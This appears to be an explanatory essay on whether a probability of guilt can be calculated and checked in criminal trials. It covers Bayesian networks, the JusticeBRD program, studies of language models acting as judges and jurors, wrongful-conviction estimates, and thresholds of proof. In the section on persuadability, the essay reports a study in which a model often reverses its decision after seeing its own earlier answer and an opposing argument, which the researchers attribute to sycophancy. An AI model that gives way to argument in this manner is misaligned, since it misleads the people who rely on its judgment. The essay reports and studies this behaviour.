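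Another reply is to use a range for the prior instead of a single value. In *State v. Boyd*, a Minnesota paternity case from 1983, an expert testified that only 1 in 1,121 unrelated men would have the genes needed to be the father. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, given this evidence, the probability that the defendant was the father is above 90% for any prior above about 0.8%. The mother's testimony alone would put the prior higher than that, so nobody has to agree on an exact prior.

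Ranges work well when one piece of evidence is strong enough to outweigh disagreement about everything else. But in Adams's case, the three DNA figures alone give a range from 36% to 98%. For Reed, the range is 20% to 80%, depending on how many other men fitted the neighbour's description. That range reflects the uncertainty, but jurors learn from it only that the case depends on something they have to decide for themselves.

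Using a range for the inputs still assumes that the diagram is correct. Neil, Fenton and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging*, propose that each side build its own model, without trying to make the two consistent. The court could then compare the models by how well they explain or predict facts that come out before or during the trial, and average them. This method at least allows for the two sides telling different stories. Meester objects that each model then needs its own prior probability, which gives people another number to disagree about.

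Networks may be more useful where no one has to rely on the final figure. Fenton and Neil's network for Sally Clark gives a 70% probability of guilt on the trial evidence and less than 0.5% once signs of disease in one of the babies are added. Neither figure deserves much trust, but her lawyers could have seen from so large a fall that medical records were worth searching for. After experts found sounds on a recording that the trial court had not considered, Smit, Lagnado and colleagues designed a network to help lawyers judge whether new evidence raises enough doubt about a conviction to justify an appeal (*Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence*, 2016).

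A language model could draw the network and fill in its tables. It would then have to answer Meester's question about why it chose 5, and it might explain 2 or 25 just as fluently. A more promising use would be to build hundreds of different networks for the same case, which no human team has time to do, and show how much their answers differ. But a narrow spread would prove little if the same model had supplied all the numbers, since it could repeat one bad guess about frightened witnesses in every network.

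## AI systems that have been built or tested as judges of guilt

JusticeBRD is the closest known system to one that would give Reed's jury the 80% figure. Jane, Simon and Cliff Mitchell published it in 2020 for use in murder trials.

The program relies on a person to read the evidence, divide the case into strands, such as a confession or an alibi, and answer standard questions about how reliable, credible, relevant and strong each strand is. The Mitchells based the questions on published guidance, including that of the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales. According to COHUBICOL, the answers become numbers, which the program reduces to five scores for the whole case. The Mitchells left out the defendant's age, race and sex, and anything that might reveal them, so that the program could not learn old prejudices.

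### From five scores to a verdict

A naive Bayes classifier turns the five scores into a probability. It is trained on cases in which someone has already labelled the defendant guilty or not guilty. For each score in a new case, it compares how common that score is in the two groups, which gives a likelihood ratio. It then multiplies the starting odds by all five ratios, as the defence did in *R v Adams*, but these ratios come from past cases rather than an expert's judgment. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that the five scores are independent. They probably aren't, since people who find a witness credible tend to find her reliable too, so the program may count the same impression twice.

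An invented example shows how much a one-point change in a score can affect the result. Suppose one score averages 6 in the guilty cases and 3 in the others, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A score of 4 then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.22, and a score of 5 has one of about 4.5. If the odds were otherwise even, raising the score from 4 to 5 would move the probability of guilt from 18% to 82%. Two careful jurors could easily differ by a point on how far they believed Reed's neighbour.

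JusticeBRD has this weakness. When the Mitchells varied the scores, a change of one point was sometimes enough to produce a wrongful conviction.

The program had been trained on only nine cases. Four were convictions that later events supported, for instance through a reliable confession, and five were miscarriages of justice. The usual version of the method needs an average and a spread for each of the five scores in each group, which makes 20 figures, and nine cases are too few to estimate them with any precision.

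The Mitchells then tested the program on 21 other cases and reported that it got all of them right. The test was so small that a program that is wrong 13% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. COHUBICOL also found that the Mitchells had used these 21 cases to see which adjustments improved the results, so the 100% score partly measures how well they had fitted the program to its own test.

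All the defendants in the training cases had been convicted by a jury. The program learned to tell sound convictions from unsound ones, but a jury must judge everyone who comes to trial, including people it would acquit without help. COHUBICOL concludes that the program could be used only after a conviction, and found no sign that anyone uses it.

### Why language models lean towards guilt

A language model can read a description of a case, so nobody has to score the evidence by hand. But someone still has to write the description, and in most research that person was a judge who had already decided the case.

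Jeong and Lee (2026) explain in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* why models that predict legal judgments can be biased toward guilt. Researchers usually train and test these models on the facts stated in written judgments. Those facts mostly follow the prosecution's account, because the court wrote them to justify a conviction. Most of the judgments in the standard collections also end in a guilty verdict. A model trained on them learns to accept the prosecution's account and predict guilt.

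Jeong and Lee collected 3,412 judgments from South Korean trial courts to measure the effect, 2,121 of them acquittals and 1,291 convictions. They first tested LJPIV, a model that another team had trained on Chinese cases, including invented acquittals meant to correct the lean towards guilt. LJPIV predicted guilt in 82.93% of the Korean cases in which the court had acquitted (its false guilty rate) and acquittal in 50.12% of those in which the court had convicted.

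LJPIV predicted guilt for about 50% of the people whom the courts convicted and 83% of those they acquitted. A guilty prediction therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.83, or about 0.6, so on these cases it was slight evidence of innocence.

Jeong and Lee blame LJPIV's poor performance on the invented acquittals. In one, a man chokes his wife to stop her from jumping off a building, keeps going until she stops reacting, then locks the door and leaves. Real acquittals are rarely so strange, so a model that has learned to rely on odd details will miss them. The move from Chinese to Korean cases may also have contributed.

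Their own system, OBJECTION, adds a defence lawyer. One language model plays both judge and lawyer, following different instructions for each role. As judge, it provisionally decides whether the facts amount to the offence. As lawyer, it argues for the defendant, and then as judge it decides again. It repeats these steps for justifications such as self-defence, and for excuses such as insanity. If the defendant wins at any stage, the system acquits.

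With Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, the false guilty rate on the Korean cases was 16.69%. The paper compares this with LJPIV's 82.93%, which is for a different model. The table compares each model's results with and without the lawyer. The last column is calculated from the two error rates, on the assumption that the courts' verdicts are correct.

| Model (all 2024) | False guilty rate, without and with the lawyer | Convictions predicted as acquittals, without and with | Likelihood ratio of a "guilty" prediction, without and with |
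| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84%, 17% | 10%, 31% | 1.1, 4.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90%, 30% | 1%, 36% | 1.1, 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37%, 46% | 45%, 19% | 1.5, 1.7 |

The lawyer clearly improved Qwen's predictions of guilt, which had been almost worthless, but a ratio of 4.1 is still far weaker than the 100 for the shoe mark in Reed's case. The lawyer raised Llama's false guilty rate. Two commercial models from 2025 gained less than Qwen did. Their false guilty rates fell from 59.71% to 58.46% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 76.75% to 61.95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

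On a set of Chinese cases with invented acquittals, adding the lawyer to Qwen cut the false guilty rate from 53.21% to 10.71% but raised the share of guilty defendants whom the system acquitted from 3.93% to 33.93%. Jeong and Lee defend this tradeoff by arguing that a false conviction is irreversible, while a false acquittal can be corrected. Many lawyers would accept that a false conviction is worse, but a false acquittal is also hard to correct in countries that rarely allow a second trial after an acquittal.

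How often the system makes each kind of error depends on the wording of the lawyer's instructions. When Jeong and Lee softened them, Qwen's false guilty rate on the Korean cases rose from 16.69% back to 58.84%. They present this as a useful control. It also means that whoever writes the instructions decides how many innocent people the system will call guilty, and a juror who saw only the verdict would not know that anyone had made this choice.

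These results have a more basic limit when applied to Reed's case. The models were given descriptions with a median length of about 575 tokens (a few hundred words) and were instructed to rely only on the facts in them. If the description says that Reed forced the door and took the laptop, a model can consider whether this amounts to burglary, but it can't assess how reliable the neighbour is or how much the shoe mark proves. Many of the Korean acquittals were for lack of proof, and gaps in the proof are hard to find in a summary of what the prosecution alleged.

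### Asking a model for a percentage

OBJECTION gives a verdict without a probability. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) asked models for both a verdict and a probability of guilt. The models read an eight-page transcript of an invented sexual assault trial that other researchers had already shown to human mock jurors. Its 24 versions varied the defendant's race (Black or White), the defendant's job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and the delay before the assault was reported (5, 20 or 35 years). Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) each judged every version 32 times, which gave 2,304 responses.

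The models' estimates of the probability of guilt averaged about 64%, and the human jurors' averaged 59%. Yet the models voted to convict in only 21% of responses, compared with 49% for the humans. Sun and colleagues infer that the models applied a higher standard of proof than the humans did. If so, a juror who heard "64%" from such a model might take it as support for a conviction, even though the model would usually have voted against one.

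The models were much more consistent than people. The standard deviation of the human ratings was between 22 and 32 points, depending on the version of the case, compared with about 12 points for o1-preview, about 10 for GPT-4o and only 2.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Consistency is one of the main attractions of the proposal, but it is desirable only when the facts are the same. Here the facts differed, and Claude's ratings still stayed close to 62% whether there was one accuser or five, and whether the accusation came after 5 years or 35.

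Across all three models, going from one accuser to five multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by about 18. This is not necessarily a bias, because additional accusers are strong evidence if the court allows the jury to hear about them and they did not influence one another. The effect of race is harder to defend. The odds of conviction were 1.58 times as high for the White defendant as for the Black one, and the human jurors had leaned the same way.

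Social status had a smaller effect, and its direction depended on how the researchers asked the question. When the models read one transcript at a time, they were slightly harsher on the dentist. When o1-preview read two transcripts side by side, it consistently rated the landscaper more likely to be guilty. A court that tested for bias with only one of these methods could correct it in the wrong direction.

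The trial was fictional, so there is no fact about whether the defendant committed the crime. The study therefore can't show whether the models' 64% or the humans' 59% was closer to the truth.

### How a defendant's words change the verdict

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study introduced JuryBench, a set of 500 invented American criminal cases written by GPT-5.4 and reviewed by a practising lawyer. Each case had two possible defendants, one who fitted a stereotype and one who did not. Twenty models played 12 jurors with political views from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and decided the cases with and without a statement from the defendant. They made about 432,000 decisions in total.

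Wu wrote the 500 cases to be arguable, and only three produced a unanimous result. On average, the most common verdict in a case accounted for 64.5% of the decisions.

The defendant's statement usually left the verdict unchanged, in 68% to 86% of decisions depending on the model. For 15 of the 20 models, the average verdict was harsher after the statement than before it. Claude Opus 4.6 moved to a more serious verdict in 13.7% of decisions and a less serious one in 7.9%, while for GPT-5.5 the two figures were almost equal, at 9.0% and 8.8%. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. In their stated reasons, some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission.

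The jurors' politics and background also mattered. Conservative jurors were harsher than liberal ones, and most models were more lenient after a statement from a defendant whose background suited the juror's politics. Wu notes that research on human juries has found similar patterns.

Such a simulation might help a lawyer rehearse a speech. It is less informative about a system that reports a probability of guilt, because Wu told the models to play people with political opinions, which a court presumably would not do. But the results show how much a few lines of background text can change a model's judgment of the same evidence.

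### How easily lawyers can persuade an AI judge

The probability of guilt should not fall just because Reed's lawyer is better than the prosecutor. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much an advocate's quality affects an AI judge. The researchers took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side. The researchers then gave 20 judge set-ups the facts and two competing arguments, always by different models, and assigned the advocates to sides at random. If the advocate made no difference, each model would win half the time.

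The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the figure ranged from 63% to over 90%. The researchers warn in Scottish Legal News' *Study* that AI judges could favour whoever has the better lawyer or the better AI tools. In a criminal trial, that side will often be the prosecution, but it could also be a rich defendant.

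Some of this influence is legitimate. Hearings exist so that arguments can sway the judge, and a stronger advocate may win by finding a better point. Suttle and Lillis tested whether better arguments win by having two copies of an advocate model argue against each other, with only one given the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. So the content of the arguments mattered, but it probably does not explain the whole effect.

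The order of the arguments should not affect a model's decision, but when Suttle and Lillis reversed it, between 11% and 58% of decisions changed, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. The highest rate came from GPT-5-nano, a small 2025 model, with its reasoning set to the minimum. The lowest came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and may be mostly ordinary variation, because the same model departed from its usual answer in 8% to 11% of runs without any arguments. The order clearly mattered for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. With its larger reasoning budget, it departed from its usual answer in only 3% of runs without arguments, but reversing the order changed 18% of its decisions.

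In another test, Suttle and Lillis had a model decide a case without arguments and then gave it an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its original decision 11% of the time when it saw only the facts and the argument, and 55% of the time when it also saw its own earlier answer, as it would in a conversation. They attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. A judge who doubted the 80% might therefore get a lower number simply by arguing with the system.

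The test used questions of law on which experts disagree, and nobody has repeated it with disputed facts. Arguments might sway a model less on questions of fact. But if a model has no basis of its own for deciding whether a neighbour saw Reed, its answer may depend even more on who describes the neighbour best.

### Three chatbots and a real conviction

On 24 October 2025, the law school of the University of North Carolina (UNC) held a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. Accounts of the event do not give the model versions. According to UNC's *AI jury finds teen not guilty*, the fictional defendant was Henry Justus, a Black 17-year-old. A younger white student said Justus had stood behind him with a "menacing" stare while someone else demanded money. Law students argued the case live, and the organisers gave the models the testimony as text.

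ChatGPT leaned towards conviction at first, Claude argued for acquittal, and Grok was "torn". After several rounds of discussion, all three voted to acquit, because standing there did not prove that Justus shared the robber's intention. In the real case behind the story, the judge convicted quickly and an appeal court upheld the conviction.

The event was a demonstration with one case and can't show whether the models or the judge were right. Joseph Kennedy, the professor who wrote the simulation, had defended the real teenager, and the students were not the real witnesses. ChatGPT's change of position may have been good deliberation or the kind of suggestibility that Suttle and Lillis measured.

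The acquittal fits one explanation of Jeong and Lee's results. These models were given a defence lawyer's arguments and facts still in dispute, rather than a court's summary of what had happened. That may have mattered more than anything about the models themselves, although a single trial is very little evidence.

The panel that discussed the trial raised objections that an accuracy score could not resolve. UNC School of Law reports that Eisha Jain, a law professor, called the idea "absolutely dystopian". Human jurors can refuse to convict someone they think guilty if they consider the prosecution unjust, and Jain doubted that an AI system would ever question why the incident was a criminal case at all. The philosopher Matthew Kotzen questioned whether language models have beliefs about the world. Most legal probabilists understand a probability of guilt as a degree of belief, so if models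 have no beliefs, a model's "80%" is not a probability of guilt in that sense. The number could still be useful, as a thermometer reading is, but only if someone had checked it against what it is supposed to measure.

### Models that apply the law to settled facts

The best results for AI judges come from experiments in which the facts were not in dispute. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already given to 31 American federal judges. The experiment varied whether an earlier decision supported the conviction and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. Only the earlier decision was legally relevant. GPT-4o generally followed it and ignored sympathy, while the human judges did nearly the opposite. When the earlier decision supported the conviction of a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the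 conviction in all 25 runs, while only 40% of the judges did.

GPT-4o could not process the whole case at once because the trial judgment averaged about 164,000 words, so it worked from a summary it had written. Newer models can process far more text, but a serious criminal case may also include hours of recordings and thousands of messages, and any summary can leave out the detail that guilt depends on.

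*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-5 (2025) and a more ordinary problem. A woman had been badly hurt in a car accident, and the judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas limited part of her compensation to $250,000, while Nebraska would allow the full $750,000. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in all of its runs. The 61 federal judges who had taken the same test chose it 52% of the time.

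The gap is striking, but part of it depends on what counts as an error. In half of the versions, the judges had to decide which state had the closest connection with the dispute, and Posner and Saran accept that this leaves room for discretion. They also suggest that some judges avoided Kansas law because they thought its limit was unjust.

Only older models without step-by-step reasoning did slightly worse than the human judges. The failures of small 2024 models on the Korean cases therefore may not carry over to the best current ones. A strong model might well apply the definition of burglary more reliably than a tired magistrate.

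But the materials in the car accident experiment included a judge's findings of fact. Nobody asked GPT-5 whether the accident had happened, who was driving or whether a witness was lying. In Reed's case the law is simple, and the verdict depends almost entirely on whether he was in the kitchen or in bed.

### The missing test

None of these studies gave a model the full evidence from real, contested trials, asked it for a probability of guilt, and compared the answers with what had happened. The Mitchells produced probabilities for real murder cases in which later events gave evidence about whether the original verdict was correct, but they had only 21 test cases and scored the evidence by hand. Sun and colleagues collected 2,304 percentages for a fictional crime. Jeong and Lee compared their system's output with thousands of real verdicts, but the system gave no percentages, and some of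 the verdicts may have been wrong.

The studies also don't test how well a strong model would judge a hesitant witness or a blurred recording, the kind of evidence that decides many trials, because every language model in them worked from text. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Wu's cases had no correct verdicts to score them against. The published scores therefore don't measure whether those models would be far better or far worse than a jury at deciding if Reed did it.

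## Whether a probability of guilt can be checked against the truth

A single case can't show whether 80% was the right probability for Reed. If he burgled the house, 80% was closer to the truth than 60%, but a system that gives everyone 80% would have been just as close. To check whether the system is calibrated, researchers would need to find out whether about 80% of the defendants it gave 80% were guilty, and do the same for its other figures.

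### Calibration and discrimination

A calibrated system can still be useless to a jury. Suppose 950 of 1,000 defendants are guilty. A system that gives every defendant a 95% probability of guilt, whatever the evidence, is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a jury identify the 50 who are innocent. It lacks discrimination in the statistical sense, which is the ability to distinguish guilty defendants from innocent ones.

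Conversely, a system could give 60% to every guilty defendant and 40% to every innocent one. A court that knew this could reach the right verdict every time, but jurors who took the 60% at face value would probably acquit all 950 guilty people.

The Brier score measures both qualities at once. For each defendant, subtract the outcome (1 if guilty, 0 if innocent) from the probability the system gave, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect and higher is worse. For the system that gives everyone 95%, it is:

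(950 × 0.05² + 50 × 0.95²) / 1,000 = 0.0475

The table compares this with two other systems judging the same 1,000 people.

| Probabilities given | Calibrated? | Separates guilty from innocent? | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% to everyone | Yes | No | 0.0475 |
| 60% to the guilty, 40% to the innocent | No | Completely | 0.16 |
| 99% to 900 people (891 guilty), 59% to the other 100 (59 guilty) | Yes | Partly | 0.0331 |

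The useless system scores well because nearly everyone is guilty, and it scores better than the system that separates everyone correctly. A low Brier score therefore means little unless compared with the score for giving every defendant the average probability. The system that gives 99% or 59% improves on that score because it puts 41 of the 50 innocent people in the group of 100 that it gives 59%.

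### Testing against verdicts

These calculations require knowing who was guilty, but courts record only verdicts. Suppose that juries convict 920 of the 950 guilty defendants and 10 of the 50 innocent ones. A system that gave every guilty defendant a probability of 1 and every innocent defendant a probability of 0 would disagree with the juries in 40 of the 1,000 cases, so its Brier score against the verdicts would be 0.04. A system that predicted every verdict with certainty, including the 10 wrongful convictions, would get a perfect score of 0.

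An acquittal also doesn't prove that the defendant is innocent. In this example, 30 of the 70 people acquitted are guilty. The juries may have been right to acquit them, if the prosecution had not proved its case, but a system could also be right to give one of them an 80% probability of guilt. A test that treats every acquitted person as innocent would count that 80% as a large error.

In the 1830s, the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson warned that figures from jury trials give only the probability that a jury will convict, not the probability that the defendant is guilty (*English Translation of Poisson's "Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements"*, 2019). The probability of conviction depends on how much certainty jurors require. The conviction rate also falls if the law requires a larger majority of jurors to convict, although this doesn't change who committed the crimes.

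### How often convictions are wrong

Researchers could at least allow for wrongful convictions if they knew how many there were, but they mostly learn of them through exonerations, in which the authorities officially clear a convicted person. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* recorded 147 exonerations in the United States that year.

Exonerated people are not typical of innocent people in prison. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) reports that death sentences are less than 0.1% of American prison sentences but led to about 12% of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012. Lawyers keep working on death penalty cases, but hardly anyone looks again at the roughly 95% of felony convictions that follow a guilty plea. A test that relied on exonerations would therefore include many murders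 and very few burglaries like Reed's.

*Measuring Innocence* (Zalman and Norris, 2021) reviews attempts to estimate the true rate. The table gives five of the estimates it discusses and one from a survey of nearly 3,000 Pennsylvania prisoners, described in the University of Pennsylvania's *Wrongful Convictions Reported for 6 Percent of Crimes*.

| Convictions studied | Method | Estimated share wrong |
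| --- | --- | --- |
| US violent crimes | Combining assumed error rates for trials and guilty pleas | 0.031% |
| New York murders | Court-ordered releases from prison | 1.4% |
| US death sentences for murder with rape, 1982–1989 | DNA exonerations as a share of cases likely to have usable DNA | 3.3% |
| US death sentences, 1973–2004 | Exonerations, adjusted for people who left death row | 4.1% |
| Pennsylvania prisoners | Anonymous claims of innocence | 6% |
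| Virginia sexual assaults, 1973–1987 | DNA tests on old samples | 11.6% |

The 4.1% comes from Gross and colleagues, who studied 7,482 people sentenced to death. Legal proceedings begun by the end of 2004 cleared 117 of them, or 1.6%. That figure is too low because most people leave death row, usually for a life sentence, and interest in their cases then fades. They were exonerated at about one-eighth the rate of people who stayed.

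The researchers therefore estimated how many people would have been cleared if everyone had remained under threat of execution. An invented example shows the method. Of 1,000 people on death row, courts clear 10 in the first decade (1%) and then move 490 to life sentences. In the second decade, they clear 10 of the remaining 500 (2%). The simple share is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, but the adjusted one is:

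1 − (0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 3%

The 4.1% estimate assumes that the 490 would have been cleared as often as the people who stayed. Gross and colleagues think that courts are more willing to reduce a sentence when they doubt the prisoner's guilt, so the true rate is probably higher. They also calculated that if a fifth of the exonerated people were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.3%. Neither figure can be applied to other crimes, since the police may pursue a murder on weaker evidence than they would accept for a burglary.

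The Virginia estimate uses DNA tests done whether or not the prisoner claimed to be innocent, so it does not depend on which claims attracted attention. The samples survived the state's destruction of other evidence because Mary Jane Burton, a forensic scientist, and colleagues she had trained had attached swabs and cuttings to their paper files. Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues (2017) analysed the test results in *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions*. In 231 sexual assault convictions, the tests showed whether the convicted person could have left the DNA. In 29 of them, or 12.6%, the result supported a claim of wrongful conviction. Adjusting for cases without a clear result gave 11.6%.

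Walsh and colleagues call this an upper bound because some of the 29 may be guilty. After reading the court files, they changed their minds about 14 convictions that an earlier study had counted as probably wrongful. In one case, the DNA was not the convicted man's, but his co-defendant had testified that both men took part in the rape, and a urologist had said the convicted man might have been impotent at the time.

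The lowest estimate is from Cassell's *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate*. Cassell assumed that 0.5% of trial convictions for violent crimes are wrong and that a fifth of all wrongful convictions follow guilty pleas. He based the second assumption on known exonerations, 17% of which involved pleas. But people who plead guilty are rarely exonerated because their cases are rarely reviewed, so their small share of exonerations is weak evidence that few innocent people plead guilty.

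Prisoners' own claims are hard to use because they may overstate the rate of wrongful convictions. Guilty people may deny their crimes even in an anonymous survey. *Estimating Wrongful Convictions* (Poveda, 2001) compared the 1.4% estimate from New York's official records with earlier surveys in which 15% of inmates said they had been wrongly convicted.

Bruce Spencer tried to measure the accuracy of verdicts without finding out who was guilty. If a judge and a jury disagree in 20 of 100 trials, at least 20 of their 200 decisions must be wrong. Using 290 American trials and statistical assumptions about the mistakes judges and juries shared, Spencer estimated that juries convicted 25% of innocent defendants and acquitted 14% of guilty ones. He also estimated that about 28% of the defendants were innocent, which would mean that about 10% of the convictions were wrong.

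Researchers could compare an AI system with judges in the same way. But if both tend to believe confident witnesses who are mistaken, the two will agree on the wrong answer, and the assumptions needed to correct for this are hard to check. Spencer did not mean his figures to apply beyond the trials he studied.

The disagreement over these rates makes high probabilities especially hard to check. If a system gives a 99% probability of guilt to every defendant whom juries convict, it implies that 1% of them are innocent. That is about 32 times the true rate if 0.031% of those convictions are wrong, but only about a quarter of the true rate if 4.1% are.

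### What court records leave out

Court records also give a misleading picture of the evidence. Courts write the facts in a published judgment after they have decided the case, and Jeong and Lee found that models trained on these facts tend to predict guilt.

Some documents even give away the answer. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, collected 4,630 decisions by Chinese prosecutors on whether to bring charges. Some of the fact descriptions stated that the evidence was sufficient, so a model could rule out a decision to drop the case for lack of evidence without considering that evidence. The researchers used a language model to find such giveaways and had legal experts remove them. This can't restore details the prosecutor left out, such as a weak alibi or a witness's hesitation.

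Most collections of court judgments also omit people who were never charged. Lu and colleagues report that Chinese courts acquit fewer than 0.1% of the people whom public prosecutors charge. A program that always predicts guilt would therefore agree with the court more than 99.9% of the time, even though it couldn't distinguish weak cases from strong ones.

They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on their own collection, which contained some cases that prosecutors had dropped. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most cases of a given kind and rarely mistakes other cases for that kind. The average was 0.90 for cases that prosecutors had pursued and 0.48 for those they had dropped.

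Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.83 on cases dropped for insufficient evidence, much better than average. This is one of the more encouraging results for the proposal, but the models also saw each case's procedural history, and a record of further investigation may have indicated that the evidence was weak. The scores measure agreement with prosecutors, who can be wrong about who committed a crime.

### One defendant, many groups

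Even a complete record of who was guilty would not show which probability is right for Reed. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 defendants an 80% probability of guilt, and 800 of them are guilty. Half of the 1,000 have earlier convictions, as Reed does. Of these 500 people, 350 (70%) are guilty, compared with 450 (90%) of the others, perhaps because the police are quicker to charge people they already know. The system is calibrated for the whole group, but it overstates the probability of guilt for people with earlier convictions.

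Reed's figure need not be 70%, because he also belongs to other groups: defendants whose shoes match a mark at the scene, defendants who say they were at home asleep, and defendants who live near the house. Each group has its own rate of guilt, and philosophers and statisticians call the problem of choosing which group to use the reference-class problem. A narrower group resembles Reed more closely but contains fewer past cases from which to estimate a rate. The group of people exactly like him contains only Reed, and its rate of guilt is either 0% or 100%.

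Checking a system's calibration doesn't show which group a defendant should be placed in. In the earlier example of 1,000 defendants, one calibrated system gave everyone a 95% probability of guilt, and another gave some of the same people 59%. The second system's better Brier score is a good reason to prefer it, but a system with more information might give one of the people at 59% a probability of 20% or 90% and also be calibrated.

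A court could have good reasons to forbid the use of a defendant's age or family income, even if they improved the score. In *Governing adjudication with AI*, Choi and Oh (2026) discuss South Korean research on predicting judgments and similarly argue that deciding whether a system should predict guilt, the applicable law or the sentence already has legal consequences.

### How the number would change the cases

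A system that passed every test before its introduction could become inaccurate once people started using it. Suppose it gives 100 people a 90% probability of guilt when they are charged, and 90 of them are guilty. Prosecutors show them the figure and offer a lighter sentence for a guilty plea. Seventy of the guilty accept, and everyone else goes to trial. Jurors then see a 90% probability of guilt for each of the 30 remaining defendants, but only 20 of them, or 67%, are guilty.

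Some innocent people might also accept the plea offer when told that a computer gives them a 90% chance of being guilty. The effect would then be smaller, and the figure would stay closer to the truth at trial, but only because more innocent people had pleaded guilty.

The police might also stop investigating once the score was high enough, and miss the phone record that would have cleared Reed. COHUBICOL warns that criminals who knew how JusticeBRD scores evidence could plan around it. Investigators who knew the method could likewise focus on whatever raised the score.

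Regular retraining would help only if the new data were reliable. If juries convict people because the system reported a 95% probability of guilt, and its makers then record those convictions as correct answers, they will count any wrongful convictions among them as accurate predictions.

### Tests with known answers

Supporters can reply that researchers only need to know the truth in some cases to test the system, not about every defendant. They can already do this for single items of evidence, as laboratories do with DNA mixtures they have made themselves. In a fingerprint study by the Miami-Dade police, examiners compared 80 prints from known people. The true source was among the people offered for comparison for 56 of the prints, but not for the other 24.

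People can dispute a test's error rate even when the correct answers are known. The *Review of several false positive error rate estimates for latent fingerprint examination* (2018) examines competing error rates that people had calculated from that study. Still, tests with known answers could show how well an AI system compares shoe marks, or perhaps how well it judges witnesses to a filmed event. They can't show whether it combines the pieces of evidence correctly or starts from sensible prior odds.

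Cases later settled by DNA come closer to testing the whole system. Researchers could give the system the original trial evidence, hide the DNA result and see what probability it reports. *The United States* (2026), a chapter in a comparative study of miscarriages of justice, says that innocence projects have used DNA to free more than 375 people. But a language model's training data may include accounts of the best-known of these cases, so the model may reproduce the known outcome instead of assessing the evidence.

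The Virginia convictions are less famous, and DNA tests strengthened the link between many of the convicted people and the crime. The data are in a public archive, according to *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions, Virginia, 1973-1987* (Walsh, 2021). Researchers would probably have to go back to the courthouses for the trial evidence, and Walsh and colleagues found detailed files for only 432 convictions.

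With only 29 probably innocent people, the results would also be imprecise. If the system wrongly gave 3 of them a high probability of guilt, its measured error rate for innocent defendants would be about 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. And DNA cannot settle a rape case in which the only dispute is over consent.

Everyone in the Virginia data had been convicted, so a good result would not show how the system treats people whom juries acquit. Researchers could add near misses, which *Predicting Erroneous Convictions* (Gould, 2013) defines as cases in which innocent people were charged but not convicted. Gould found that false confessions and official errors were about as common in these cases as in wrongful convictions. Researchers could therefore use near misses to test whether a system gives a low probability of guilt to an innocent person who confessed, though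 these cases too include only people whose innocence was discovered.

Staged crimes would give researchers the most control. Researchers could ask some volunteers to take a laptop from an office and others to run an innocent errand there, then have real detectives interview everyone and collect the evidence. The system would receive a complete case file, and the researchers would know who took the laptop. They could repeat the experiment with better witnesses, worse lighting or a false alibi. But volunteers who face no punishment may lie differently from people who fear prison, and few people would volunteer for staged versions of serious crimes such as murder.

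The researchers would also decide how many volunteers were thieves. If half were, and the system gave someone 80%, the evidence would have a likelihood ratio of 4. The same evidence would imply about 90% in a court where 70% of defendants were guilty, and almost 99% where 95% were. Someone would have to choose a starting rate to convert the result into a probability for a real defendant, and the experiment can't supply that rate.

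## Whether proof beyond reasonable doubt can be a number

A juror who hears that Reed is 80% likely to be guilty still has to decide whether 80% is enough. In the late 1960s, John Kaplan and Alan Cullison proposed that jurors could work this out by comparing how bad it would be to convict an innocent person with how bad it would be to acquit a guilty one.

### From the cost of mistakes to a threshold

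Suppose that convicting an innocent person is k times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and call the probability of guilt P. If the jury convicts, there is a chance of 1 − P that it has made the worse mistake, so the expected cost is k × (1 − P). If it acquits, there is a chance of P that it has made the lesser mistake, so the expected cost is P. Convicting has the lower expected cost when:

P > k × (1 − P), which is the same as P > k / (k + 1)

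If k is 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. If k is 100, it is 100/101, or about 99%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, k is 1 and the threshold is 50%, which fits the usual standard in civil cases, where the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, so under this rule a jury should convict Reed only if it thinks k is below 4.

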